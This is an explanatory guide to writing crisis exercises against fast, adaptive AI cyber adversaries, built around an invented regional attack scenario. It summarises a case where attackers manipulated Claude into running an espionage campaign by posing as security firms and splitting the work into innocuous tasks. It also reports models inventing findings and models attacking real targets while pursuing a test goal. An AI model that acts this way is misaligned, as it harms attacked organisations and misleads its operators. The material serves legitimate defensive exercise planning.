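# Writing crisis exercises with fast, adaptive and unprecedented AI adversaries

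## How crisis exercises work and why a fast AI adversary strains them

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which the people who would manage an emergency work through an invented one. Governments, armed forces, hospitals and companies use these exercises to test whether their plans work and their staff know what to do. The practice owes much to the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which officers gave orders over a map and an umpire decided the results. Cyberattacks are now a common subject. In June 2026, some 5,000 experts spent two days on a simulated attack on Europe's railways and shipping, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). A month later, members of the US Congress worked through simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers get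 taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026).

In most exercises the attacker has been a person or a group of people. It may now be an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Such an adversary may act many times while the players make one decision. It may also strike many targets at once, change its method when something blocks it, or behave in ways that nobody has seen before. The usual exercise format is poorly suited to such an adversary because of how organisers build exercises.

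### The parts of an exercise

Organisers start from objectives, the things they want to test or practise. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the example of testing whether an incident response team can detect and contain a campaign of fraudulent emails within two hours. The objectives determine the scenario, which describes what has happened before play begins and what will happen during it. For a cyberattack, the scenario includes an attack path, the steps the attacker takes to get from outside a network to its goal.

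Players usually receive the background in advance and learn the rest through injects, which are pieces of news or events that the organisers give them during the exercise, such as an email from a hospital manager, a mock news bulletin or a system alert. The organisers keep the injects in a timed list. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the American doctrine for such exercises, each entry has a scenario time, a sender, a recipient, a message and the response that the organisers expect. The list is therefore both a script for the adversary and a forecast of what the players will do. The doctrine is still current; in June 2026 the US government asked for public comment on the programme's documentation (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, Federal Register, 2026).

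The players who defend or respond form the blue team. The red team, which can be people or software, plays the adversary. A control team, often called the white cell, runs the exercise, releases the injects and can stop play. Many tabletop exercises have no red team, and a member of the control team reads out what the adversary has done. Names vary between countries. The British Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) uses "red cell" for the people who play the threat. Other organisations reserve that term for a small group asked, before an exercise, to imagine threats that ordinary analysis misses.

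Exercises are played in turns, in which players receive information and make decisions. Each turn represents a stated span of time in the scenario, so an hour in the room might cover a whole night of the crisis. The Cabinet Office divides each turn of its more adversarial exercises, which it calls stress tests, into three parts: 20% for the adversary's action, 60% for the defenders' reaction and the adversary's challenge to it, and 20% for drawing the results together. In a one-hour turn, these parts last 12, 36 and 12 minutes.

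Somebody also has to decide what the moves led to, which is called adjudication. If the blue team announces that it has cut off an infected network, for example, the adjudicator decides whether the attacker got out first. The Cabinet Office gives the exercise controller the final word on routine questions, with a panel of experienced outsiders to advise on contentious ones. After the last turn, organisers commonly hold a "hot" debrief before anybody leaves the room and a "cold" one days or weeks later, when people have had time to reflect, and then write a report.

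### What a tabletop exercise and a live-fire exercise can each test

In a tabletop exercise, participants say what they would do as a simulated crisis unfolds, without touching a real machine. The discussion can reveal that two organisations each believe they are in charge, or that a plan relies on a telephone system the attack has just disabled. Participants learn about the intruder from an inject, so the exercise doesn't test whether staff would have noticed it. When a participant says "we isolate the network", the discussion usually moves on as if that were already done, although it might take ten minutes or two days.

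In a live-fire exercise, attackers carry out real attacks on working computer systems while defenders try to stop them. The systems are built for the exercise and run on a closed network known as a cyber range. The exercise runs in real time, so defenders find out at once if they are slow or wrong. The largest such exercise, run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, drew more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Locked Shields 2026*. A range is weaker as a test of policy. It contains copies of only some systems and none of the patients or customers who depend on them, and the people who would decide to shut off a city's water are seldom the ones defending the systems.

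Most organisations choose tabletop exercises because they take less time and money than operational ones. Zacharis and colleagues estimate that a tabletop exercise takes four to eight weeks to plan and a full operational one takes 32 weeks or more. The MS-ISAC, a body through which American state and local governments share information on cyber threats, points out in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025) that these governments often have little staff time or money even for tabletop exercises. An AI adversary is also hardest to design for in a tabletop exercise, because the exercise moves at the speed of conversation.

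### What the format takes for granted

**Speed.** In the exercise, the adversary waits while the blue team talks. This does little harm if the attacker is a person who won't look at the results until tomorrow morning. It matters more when the attacker has a short decision cycle, the time it needs to act, see the result and choose the next action. Suppose the cycle takes ten minutes (an illustrative figure) and a turn represents four hours. Without the pause, the adversary would complete 24 cycles while the players settled on one set of decisions, and those decisions would answer a situation that had already passed. Human attackers also keep acting while defenders talk, so the difference is one of degree, but 24 cycles per turn is enough for the pause to distort the exercise.

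The standard advice makes this worse. Zacharis and colleagues warn organisers not to release events too rapidly, "as this can paralyse response efforts". This is sound teaching advice, because people who are overwhelmed learn little. But a fast attacker causes paralysis, so an organiser who always keeps events to a comfortable pace will never find out what the players do at a faster one.

**Simultaneity.** The control team narrates the attack one development at a time. Zacharis and colleagues allow incidents to overlap, but they reasonably recommend concentrating on two or three critical processes or systems per exercise, because a broader test dilutes the results. An AI adversary can run in many copies and attack many systems at once. If it hits 40 systems and the facilitator spends a minute on each, reading out the updates takes 40 minutes, and the Cabinet Office's division of a one-hour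 turn allows only 12 minutes for this. Cutting the 40 systems to three would make for a better discussion, but it would also remove the main difficulty, which is that 40 sets of users want the same few engineers at the same time.

**Adaptation.** A list of injects written weeks ahead works only if the players do roughly what its writers expected. When players stray, *HSEEP* has the control team release a contingency inject, an extra event that gives them another opportunity to meet the objective. This correction always brings the players back toward the script. With an adversary that adapts, the control team has to change the script to fit what the players have done, because once they have closed one route, later events on the list may no longer make sense.

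Organisers cannot write every variation in advance. Three possible choices in each of six turns give 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, different courses of play. The alternative to a script is free play, in which the adversary chooses its own moves. The Cabinet Office's stress tests partly work this way, since players' decisions affect what happens next. With free play, organisers can no longer promise that the exercise will reach every objective.

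**Novelty.** Scenario writers base their attackers on past incidents. Zacharis and colleagues tell planners to examine the most prevalent threats in their sector and then pick a plausible culprit, such as a criminal gang for ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays). In *Cyber Europe*, ENISA says its own exercise scenarios are "inspired by real-case events and threats". The Cabinet Office asks only that a scenario be sensible enough that participants do not dispute it. These rules are useful because players who find a scenario silly stop taking part in earnest, and a small firm gains little from rehearsing an attack it will never face. But the same rules almost automatically exclude an unprecedented adversary, because no past incidents support it and some of the experts in the room will object that things do not work that way.

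The four difficulties can occur separately. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread very fast and hit thousands of targets while doing the same thing to each. A human spy may adapt constantly but move slowly. A designer can therefore choose which of the four to include in an exercise, and a first attempt probably should not include them all at full strength.

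### A worked example

In this invented case, a regional government, a power company, a water company and six hospitals hold a one-day exercise against an AI-run cyberattack on 40 of their systems. The choice of victims is realistic enough. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on basic utilities. Two months later, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) covered research on AI's growing skill at such attacks.

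| Organisation | Systems attacked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regional government | 7 | Email, public warning messages, emergency call routing |
| Power company | 9 | Control room, remote access to substations, outage map |
| Water company | 6 | Pump control, chemical dosing, water-quality alarms |
| Six hospitals | 18 (three each) | Patient records, laboratory results, heating and ventilation |

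Twenty-four players sit at four tables, one for each row. Each table has six players, within the five to eight the Cabinet Office suggests for a group. The day has six one-hour turns. In the first draft, each turn represents four hours, so play covers the first 24 hours of the attack. The main objective is to decide which systems to disconnect, and who may order it, within 30 scenario minutes of the first confirmed intrusion. The pumps need electricity, and the hospitals need both electricity and water, so disconnecting a substation to save it may harm a ward several kilometres away.

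A planner who followed custom might draft a scenario that opens with a suspicious email at the power company, blacks out a district in the second turn, and reaches the water company in the third and the hospitals in the fourth. This would give each table a turn to respond and the players hours of warning, but an AI-run attack could do all of it within the first turn. The draft also puts a 30-minute deadline inside a four-hour turn, so the players' most important decision is due before they have had a chance to speak.

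Exercises also take months to plan. Zacharis and colleagues estimate the lead time in months as six plus (days of play × complexity × number of stakeholder groups) ÷ the planners' experience, with complexity and experience each rated from one to five. A one-day exercise with four groups and a rating of three for both complexity and experience would take ten months. AI systems improve a good deal in ten months, so an adversary modelled on the systems available at the first planning meeting will be out of date by the day of the exercise.

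### The order of the design decisions

Designers do best to fix the adversary's characteristics before anyone writes the scenario. They can do this with an adversary specification, a short written statement, based on evidence, of the adversary's speed, reach, skill, goals and limits. Without one, writers tend to make the adversary as fast or as slow as the story requires.

The designer next decides how to show that speed to players who need time to think. This raises the question of pre-delegated authority, which is permission given in advance for a person or system to act when set conditions are met, without asking again. In the worked example, an engineer with such permission could disconnect a substation while the managers were still arranging to meet. The designer then works out how to present many targets at once and how freely the adversary may respond to what the players do.

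After drafting a scenario, the designer can check whether it has drifted back toward familiar threats, and can look for stranger ideas from a red cell, fiction or the methods of futures research. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and nobody can readily stop it, needs its own scenario because there may be no human attacker to deter or bargain with.

After these questions, the designer has to decide whether AI should help write the material or play the adversary, whether to run live attacks on a range, and how to keep an AI attacker from leaving the range. The designer also has to decide what the organisers may claim afterwards about the players' readiness, and should do so before the exercise, when there is no result to defend.

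## Setting the adversary's speed, reach and skill from evidence

An adversary specification fits on one page and has seven fields: the adversary's decision cycle, the number of targets it works on in parallel, its skill, its reaction to being blocked, its goal, its dependence on human operators, and what it cannot do. The designer fills them in before writing the plot and gives each value a source and a date. The control team then uses the page during play. For example, if an engineer at the water company announces that she is unplugging the chemical dosing system, the control team can use the adversary's written speed to calculate whether it reached the system first.

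Some exercises can use a less precise description of the adversary. In July 2026 the US Army presented executives from 14 technology firms with a Pacific crisis set in 2027. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, described an adversary whose attacks adapted "arguably faster than a human defender could keep up with", according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. That description was enough for a seminar in which each executive offered suggestions in turn, but it would not answer the question about the dosing system.

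### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Much of the evidence for these fields comes from one case, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, discovered in September 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to break into networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

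The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, then stepped in mainly to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, authorise the use of stolen passwords, and decide which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and getting inside. The human operator spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Stealing and sorting the contents of a database took Claude two to six hours and a person five to 20 minutes.

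These approval points give the players weaknesses to exploit. Operators sleep, and a government can threaten or arrest them. A ten-minute wait for a signature is also a long delay for an adversary with a short decision cycle. A specification should therefore state which decisions still need a person and how long that person takes to answer.

It is safer to define the adversary's decision cycle by an event that players can notice, such as an attempt to take over one system, than by its request rate. At its peak, the operation that Anthropic observed made several requests per second, but a request is one small step, such as trying a password. Players will never see individual requests, only the fall of a system, which took hours in this case. A designer who used the request rate as the decision cycle would create an adversary thousands of times faster than the real one.

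The account is limited as evidence because it comes from a single company describing the misuse of its own product, and it covers a model that is now more than a year old. The company does report, unflatteringly, that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

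### Speed and reach

Security companies measure breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike counts only the intrusions it saw, and it has a commercial interest in alarming figures because it sells protection against intrusions. Most of these intrusions had human criminals at the keyboard. The average is still a useful minimum for how fast an AI adversary spreads, since an exercise designer would need a reason to make software slower than people.

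The Slammer worm spread across the internet in minutes without any AI agents, so designers can cite it to players who object that no real attack moves that fast. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues, who reconstructed the outbreak that year, found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. However, it exploited only that one flaw, and Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. A designer who bases an adversary's speed on Slammer needs separate evidence to make the adversary cunning as well.

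The second case, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, had no attacker in the usual sense. American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators concluded that a large automated sale of futures contracts had set off a rush of selling by other programs. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another. The slide in the futures market ended after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. People had no time to confer, and the halt worked because the exchange had set its conditions in advance.

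An adversary's reach depends partly on what each attack costs, and that cost is low. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports what it cost to have one agent attack a simulated company network. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models from late 2025 and early 2026, so 40 attempts at once would cost about $3,400. With GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, 40 attempts would cost about $1,840. A criminal gang could afford either, so a designer cannot use cost as a reason to limit the adversary to three or four targets.

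### Skill

The best public measurements of skill come from cyber ranges on which an AI agent attacks alone. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, which an agent must complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May a newer version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In July Claude Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten, according to its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks.

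Harder ranges distinguish the models better. "Doing Life" resembles "The Last Ones" but has antivirus software on every machine and some other basic protections. As of July, no model had completed it, though Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. On "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system, only Mythos Preview had succeeded, in three of ten attempts.

The newest figures come from CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks designed by the security testing company Irregular. Unlike AISI's ranges, it includes simulated employees, who may or may not be careful, and monitoring that responds to the attacker. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a success rate of 76.3% for the Anthropic model of that name, released in November 2026, and 61.7% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. The same table lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models faced different tasks, so the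 gap between the companies means little.

AISI's ranges have no active defenders to respond to the alarms the software records, and the agent starts with a foothold inside the network. The results therefore overstate how well the AI would do in real attacks. The lack of defenders matters less to an exercise designer, because the blue team will supply the defence. The designer needs evidence of how far the adversary gets if the players do nothing, and AISI measured something close to that. But the ranges don't test how the attacker gets in, so the scenario has to explain it.

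A designer should also write down the adversary's computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on AISI's first two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing power spent brought a roughly equal gain in performance, with no plateau. The same model is therefore a stronger opponent when run by a state than by a teenager, because the state can afford more computing power.

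Another part of skill is the ability to find flaws that nobody else knows about, called zero-days. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a widely used web browser, with up to 64 subordinate agents and almost no human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release. An attack on an operating system took up to 12 hours. These times suggest that an AI adversary may start a scenario with several zero-days, but should not find a new one in well-protected software within ten minutes of the players closing a route.

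### Reaction to being blocked

The evidence on adaptability is mixed. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw in the same software and used that to get in. Most people mean this kind of behaviour when they call an adversary adaptive. CyScenarioBench scores also reflect it, because the scenarios require an agent to recover from failures.

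Models also get stuck. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 lists repeatedly trying actions that are not working as one of the model's weaknesses in research work. When Mythos Preview first failed on "Cooling Tower" in April, it stalled in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment. A realistic adversary would therefore switch routes most of the time but sometimes waste effort on a blocked one. No public source gives a ratio, so the designer has to choose one and label it as invented.

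### Goal and limits

Performance tests don't measure an attacker's goals. For a human-directed attack, the record of past operations is better evidence of them. *Red Kraken* describes a game that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran for members of Congress in July 2026. They played against a simulated China, an AI adversary built from Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations. Its goal of delaying American forces during a crisis over Taiwan determined where it attacked. It had a limited stock of tokens to spend across ten kinds of target, so it couldn't attack everything at full strength. An AI system acting on its own may pursue a goal that no strategist would choose, such as finishing a test. That goal led models that OpenAI and AISI were evaluating in July 2026 to attack real targets.

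Designers are most likely to leave blank the field for what the adversary cannot do. Without it, the players face an opponent that can do anything, and they have no reason to choose one defence over another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports some limits. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but it solved none in the hardest group and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. It was about as good as its predecessor at avoiding detection, succeeding in 52% of such tasks compared with 51%. Players who watch their networks should therefore have a fair chance of detecting the adversary.

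Writers need to take more care with attacks on industrial equipment, because the results on "Cooling Tower" are poor but AISI draws no strong conclusion from them about such attacks. An exercise could reasonably let the adversary lock operators out of a pump's controls, but letting it run the pump with precision is harder to justify. Each of these limits needs a date, since a new model could remove any of them before the exercise takes place.

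### Today's ability or next year's

The designer must then decide whether to model the AI systems that exist at the planning stage or those that may exist 12 to 18 months later. An adversary based on measured ability is easy to defend to sceptical players, but it becomes outdated. The regional exercise in the worked example takes ten months to plan, and between April and July 2026 alone the best result on "The Last Ones" rose from three successes in ten attempts to eight.

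A projection needs a rate of change. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used a 50% success rate, found a doubling every 5.7 months. If either rate continued, models could complete tasks four to six times as long in 12 months and nine to 14 times as long in 18 months.

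The arithmetic is uncertain. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and the best models of spring 2026 already completed nearly all of the long tasks, so the test can no longer measure how good they are. Those models also exceeded the earlier trend. AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up, while Anthropic later judged from a broader index of its own models' abilities that the jump was a one-time event. Most importantly, the trend tracks the length of tasks models can complete, not how fast they work, so a model that can complete tasks six times as long may not take over a network six times as fast.

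Projections fail when players dismiss them as fantasy. An engineer who has run a substation for 20 years may say that nothing can do what the facilitator has just described, and the group then spends half an hour arguing about it. Showing the measured value beside the projected one helps, because the engineer can then dispute a particular number and the control team can change it. Projecting only some of the fields also helps. The congressional game was set about a year ahead, in summer 2027, but its adversary's habits came from documented operations.

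Planners can also choose between a projection and today's best measured result according to who the attacker is. A state may have access to the most advanced models, so a projection suits it. Criminals are more likely to depend on models that anyone can download, and AISI found that the best of these trailed the most capable restricted models by four to seven months. If that gap holds, criminals will have the skills of today's restricted models by the day of an exercise held ten months after the first planning meeting, so today's best measured result is a fair estimate of their ability. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not repeat the large jump of spring 2026 on the same schedule, so planners should check again before they print the injects.

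The choice of values also depends on the exercise's purpose. A company testing whether its current procedures would work next month should use measured values. A region deciding who may disconnect a hospital's systems has more reason to use projected values, because its rule may stand for years.

### The specification for the worked example

For the regional exercise, the designer chooses a criminal group as the adversary, bases its skill on current measurements and projects its speed about a year ahead. All the values are invented.

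| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Decision cycle | Two minutes |
| Targets in parallel | 40 systems in nine organisations |
| Skill | Takes one further system per cycle unless blocked; arrives with two unknown software flaws and finds no more that day |
| Reaction to being blocked | Loses that cycle, turns to another system, and later tries a second route to the first if one exists |
| Goal | To hold enough systems at once to extort a single large payment from the region |
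| Dependence on human operators | The group chose the targets and approved the attack beforehand; the AI needs no approval during play |
| Cannot do | Reach a system that staff have physically disconnected; break into a fully hardened system; operate pumps or dosing equipment with precision |

If nobody blocks it, this adversary holds 15 systems after 30 minutes and all 40 after 80 minutes. Because it works on all of them from the start, a system falls after 41 minutes on average. That is 1.5 to 6 times as fast as the one to four hours in Anthropic's 2025 example. To make this speed plausible, the players' background material should say that the intruder spent several days mapping the networks before the exercise begins.

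The success rate is the least realistic value. The 2025 campaign broke into only a handful of its 30 targets, whereas this adversary succeeds every time unless somebody stops it. A designer who expects objections could let one attempt in five fail, in line with the eight successes in ten on "The Last Ones". That comparison is loose because AISI counted takeovers of whole networks, not single systems. With that failure rate, the adversary would hold about 12 systems after 30 minutes and need about 100 minutes to take all 40.

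The change makes little difference to the main problem, because each turn in the first draft of the exercise represents four hours and both versions of the attack end before the first turn is half over. If every attempt succeeds, the decision cycle would have to be longer than six minutes for the attack to last beyond that turn.

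## Representing machine speed when players need time to think

The adversary in the regional exercise completes a decision cycle every two minutes. If the region's leaders make one decision every 30 minutes, the adversary acts 15 times for each decision they make. Over four hours, it takes 120 actions while they make eight decisions. For any other exercise, the designer can calculate the number of cycles per turn by dividing the scenario time that a turn represents by the length of the adversary's decision cycle.

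Very short turns would even up the number of moves each side gets but make the exercise impractically long. If each turn took an hour to play and represented two minutes, the 80-minute attack would take 40 hours to play. The first draft's turns, which each represent four hours, are too long because the attack ends before the players' first decisions take effect.

Turns of 30 scenario minutes are a reasonable compromise for the attack, with longer turns for the aftermath. An hour of play then represents half an hour of the crisis, and the adversary moves once every four minutes of play. The control team should explain this at the start, because players who argue for 40 minutes use up 20 minutes of the crisis, during which the adversary moves ten times.

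### Ways of running the clock

The simplest method is to jump ahead. After the players decide, the control team moves the clock forward and a facilitator briefs them on the damage, for example that 15 systems have fallen in the past half hour. Some jumps are much longer, such as the week between turns in RAND's exercise about a rogue AI agent. Jumping ahead suits questions about the aftermath, such as which systems to restore first and whether the hospitals should divert ambulances. It is poor at showing what the players could have done differently, because they hear about the losses only once they are complete. They may also assume that the adversary has stopped, since nothing more happens until the next jump. Handing out a timeline of the losses helps with both problems. The facilitator can then ask where on the timeline a decision would have made a difference, and who could have made it.

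To let the players' orders affect an attack in progress, the control team can give the adversary several moves for each move the players make. The players write down their orders, and the control team works through the 15 cycles in sequence, checking when each order takes effect. Suppose the water company orders an engineer to unplug the chemical dosing system, and the job takes ten minutes. The order succeeds only if the adversary hasn't taken over that system in its first five cycles.

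This is a lot of work for the control team. The Cabinet Office's format gives the adversary 12 minutes, which allows 48 seconds for each of 15 cycles, or six seconds for each of 120. A spreadsheet prepared beforehand can do most of the calculation. If the control team chooses all 15 moves at once, the players experience a single heavy blow and conclude that the adversary is strong, when the designer wanted to show that it is quick. At least some of the later moves therefore have to depend on the results of earlier ones in the same turn.

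With a continuous clock, the adversary keeps acting while the players talk. The control team projects the clock and a board showing the 40 systems, and one system turns red every two minutes. At real speed, the whole attack fits into a morning. Live-fire exercises already run this way, but in a tabletop exercise the clock makes players notice things about their own meetings that they usually miss, such as how long they take to agree on who is chairing.

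A continuous clock also makes the players look faster than they would be in a real crisis, because all 24 are already in the room and nobody has to telephone them first. The control team can correct for this by keeping each decision-maker outside until a realistic call-out time has passed. The clock also favours whoever speaks first, and it can overwhelm people. Running it for 20 or 30 minutes and then holding a discussion is probably enough.

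Organisers can also run the attack at speed, then replay it from the beginning, stopping at, say, minutes 2, 4, 10 and 20. At each stop, the players see only the alarms that staff would have had by then, and they discuss who knew what and who had the authority to act. This is a good way to find warnings that didn't reach the people who needed them, such as an alarm at the power company that nobody passed on to the hospitals.

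Replays suffer from hindsight. The players now know that the alarm at minute 2 was real, and half an hour of calm discussion makes a decision at minute 4 look easier than it would have been. Asking players to write down their decisions during the fast run, before they learn the outcome, gives the organisers a record made without hindsight to compare with the replay.

### Writing the decisions in advance

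In all these methods, people try to keep up with the adversary during the attack, and with a two-minute cycle they mostly can't. The alternative is for the players to write pre-delegated authority before the attack begins. The control team then carries out their instructions at machine speed, without asking them further questions.

A usable rule specifies the trigger, the action, who or what carries it out, which systems it leaves alone, and who may reverse it. "Isolate affected systems if the situation is serious" is unusable because the control team can't tell when it applies. The control team should follow each rule exactly as the players wrote it. If the team fills gaps by guessing what the players meant, the players won't discover what they left out.

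For the regional exercise, the players might agree that if monitoring software detects intrusions on two systems within ten minutes, duty staff at all nine organisations will disconnect their listed systems without further approval. Suppose the software detects each intrusion as soon as the system falls, and disconnection is immediate. The first system falls at minute 2 and the second at minute 4, which triggers the rule, so the region loses two systems. If the leaders instead meet for 30 minutes before ordering the same disconnection, the region loses 15.

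The rule saves 13 systems because it acts 26 minutes sooner and the adversary takes one system every two minutes. Disconnection is never immediate, and if staff need ten minutes to pull out the cables, the losses rise to seven systems under the rule and 20 after the meeting. The specification protects only systems that staff have physically disconnected, so the players have to name somebody who will be on site at three in the morning.

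The control team also has to check that the standing rule could still be carried out during the attack. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to include robotic combat vehicles, with rules for countermeasures such as jamming. Opponents could exploit the weaknesses of remotely controlled vehicles more easily than those of autonomous or crewed vehicles. A standing rule has a similar weakness if it relies on a message from headquarters. The regional government's email is among the 40 targets, so if the order to disconnect goes out by email, the control team should check whether it is still working at minute 4.

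### The cost of a false alarm

Players who have only seen a standing rule stop a real attack will tend to write one that acts too readily, so they also need to see a rule triggered by a false alarm. The table below uses invented figures to compare three ways of deciding over ten years, with one real attack. It assumes that a captured system is out of service for three days and a disconnected one for two hours. Single false alarms come once a month, and two coincide once every two years. It also assumes that leaders who meet always recognise a false alarm.

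| Way of deciding | Systems captured in the attack | Hours of service lost in the attack | False alarms acted on | Hours of service lost to false alarms | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders meet for 30 minutes | 15 | 1,130 | 0 | 0 | 1,130 |
| Rule acts on one alarm | 1 | 150 | 120 | 9,600 | 9,750 |
| Rule acts on two alarms | 2 | 220 | 5 | 400 | 620 |

Each false alarm takes 40 systems down for two hours, a loss of 80 hours of service. Acting on a single alarm gives the best result in the attack but by far the worst over the ten years. Waiting for a second alarm loses one more system and avoids 115 needless shutdowns. But the ranking depends on the assumptions. If the two-alarm rule led to 12 false alarms in ten years instead of the table's five, it would lose 1,180 hours, slightly more than the meeting.

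Adding up hours also treats all systems as equally important, although two hours without emergency call routing could kill people and two hours without the outage map is only a nuisance. Players usually respond by exempting the most sensitive systems from the rule and leaving them to a human decision. They should openly discuss the risk they are accepting, which is that the adversary may reach those systems first. An adversary that learns of the rule could also fake two alarms to make the defenders switch off 40 systems.

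Nuclear forces have faced a more serious version of this trade-off. *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020) describes Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in case an American strike killed its leaders. If Perimeter detected a nuclear explosion and received no signals from Moscow, it would alert launch officers, who already had authority to retaliate without further orders.

Klare also recounts that in September 1983 a Soviet watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, received an electronic warning of an American missile attack. Petrov waited before reporting it, then told his superiors that he thought it was a computer error, which it was. Such doubts were possible because there was time for them. American warning systems could give leaders as much as 30 minutes to assess a report of long-range missiles, whereas some newer missiles may arrive in five. The region's rule involves the same trade-off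 on a small scale, because somebody might have noticed a mistake in the 26 minutes it saves.

### Escalation in RAND's 2020 wargame

Standing rules become more dangerous when both sides have them. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in a wargame, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The lead author, Yuna Huh Wong, described the scenario in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions could lead to machine-speed escalation.

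The players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons, and they used those settings to signal resolve and commitment. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) explains why such a setting might work as a threat. If a government openly sets a weapon to fire autonomously once an opponent crosses a preset line, the opponent can't hope that somebody will lose their nerve. Sacks gives the example of a naval blockade by autonomous vessels that attack anything within a set distance. In his framework, the arrangement is most stable when the vessels behave predictably and the other side knows where the line is.

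In RAND's game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate actions unintentionally provoked the other. The machines escalated in ways the players neither expected nor could manage, and the fighting spread until people died. Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". Before the game, the designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without anyone much caring.

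RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), by Burgess Laird, who contributed to the report, explains how this could happen. A country that fears a sudden, crippling attack is under pressure to strike first. Once fighting begins, it may move faster than leaders can exchange messages or consider a diplomatic way out. If one side slows its operations to show restraint, a machine programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may attack during the lull. Laird was writing about a future confrontation between the United States and Russia, so his article offers a plausible explanation of the game's result, not an account of what happened in it.

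A designer can reproduce this mechanism without software. Each team writes its standing rules and seals them in an envelope, and the control team runs the two sets against each other. One team might tell its vessels to follow any ship that withdraws, while the other tells its vessels to fire on anything within five kilometres. Each rule looks cautious to the team that wrote it, but together they turn a withdrawal into an exchange of fire. Afterwards, the players can open the envelopes and find the exact pair of rules that caused the escalation.

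RAND's result is weak evidence about how likely such escalation is, because it comes from one exploratory game about imaginary weapons in which people had to decide how the machines would behave. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Both results may be right, since the CSIS trial tested players' beliefs about a rival, whereas RAND's players had to respond to what the machines did. Still, designers shouldn't assume that fast machines always make a crisis worse.

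### The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0

How much authority to give defensive software was also a central question in AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, the Army's Pacific-crisis seminar for technology executives. The half-day exercise took place at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent policy group, helped design the exercise and moderate the discussion.

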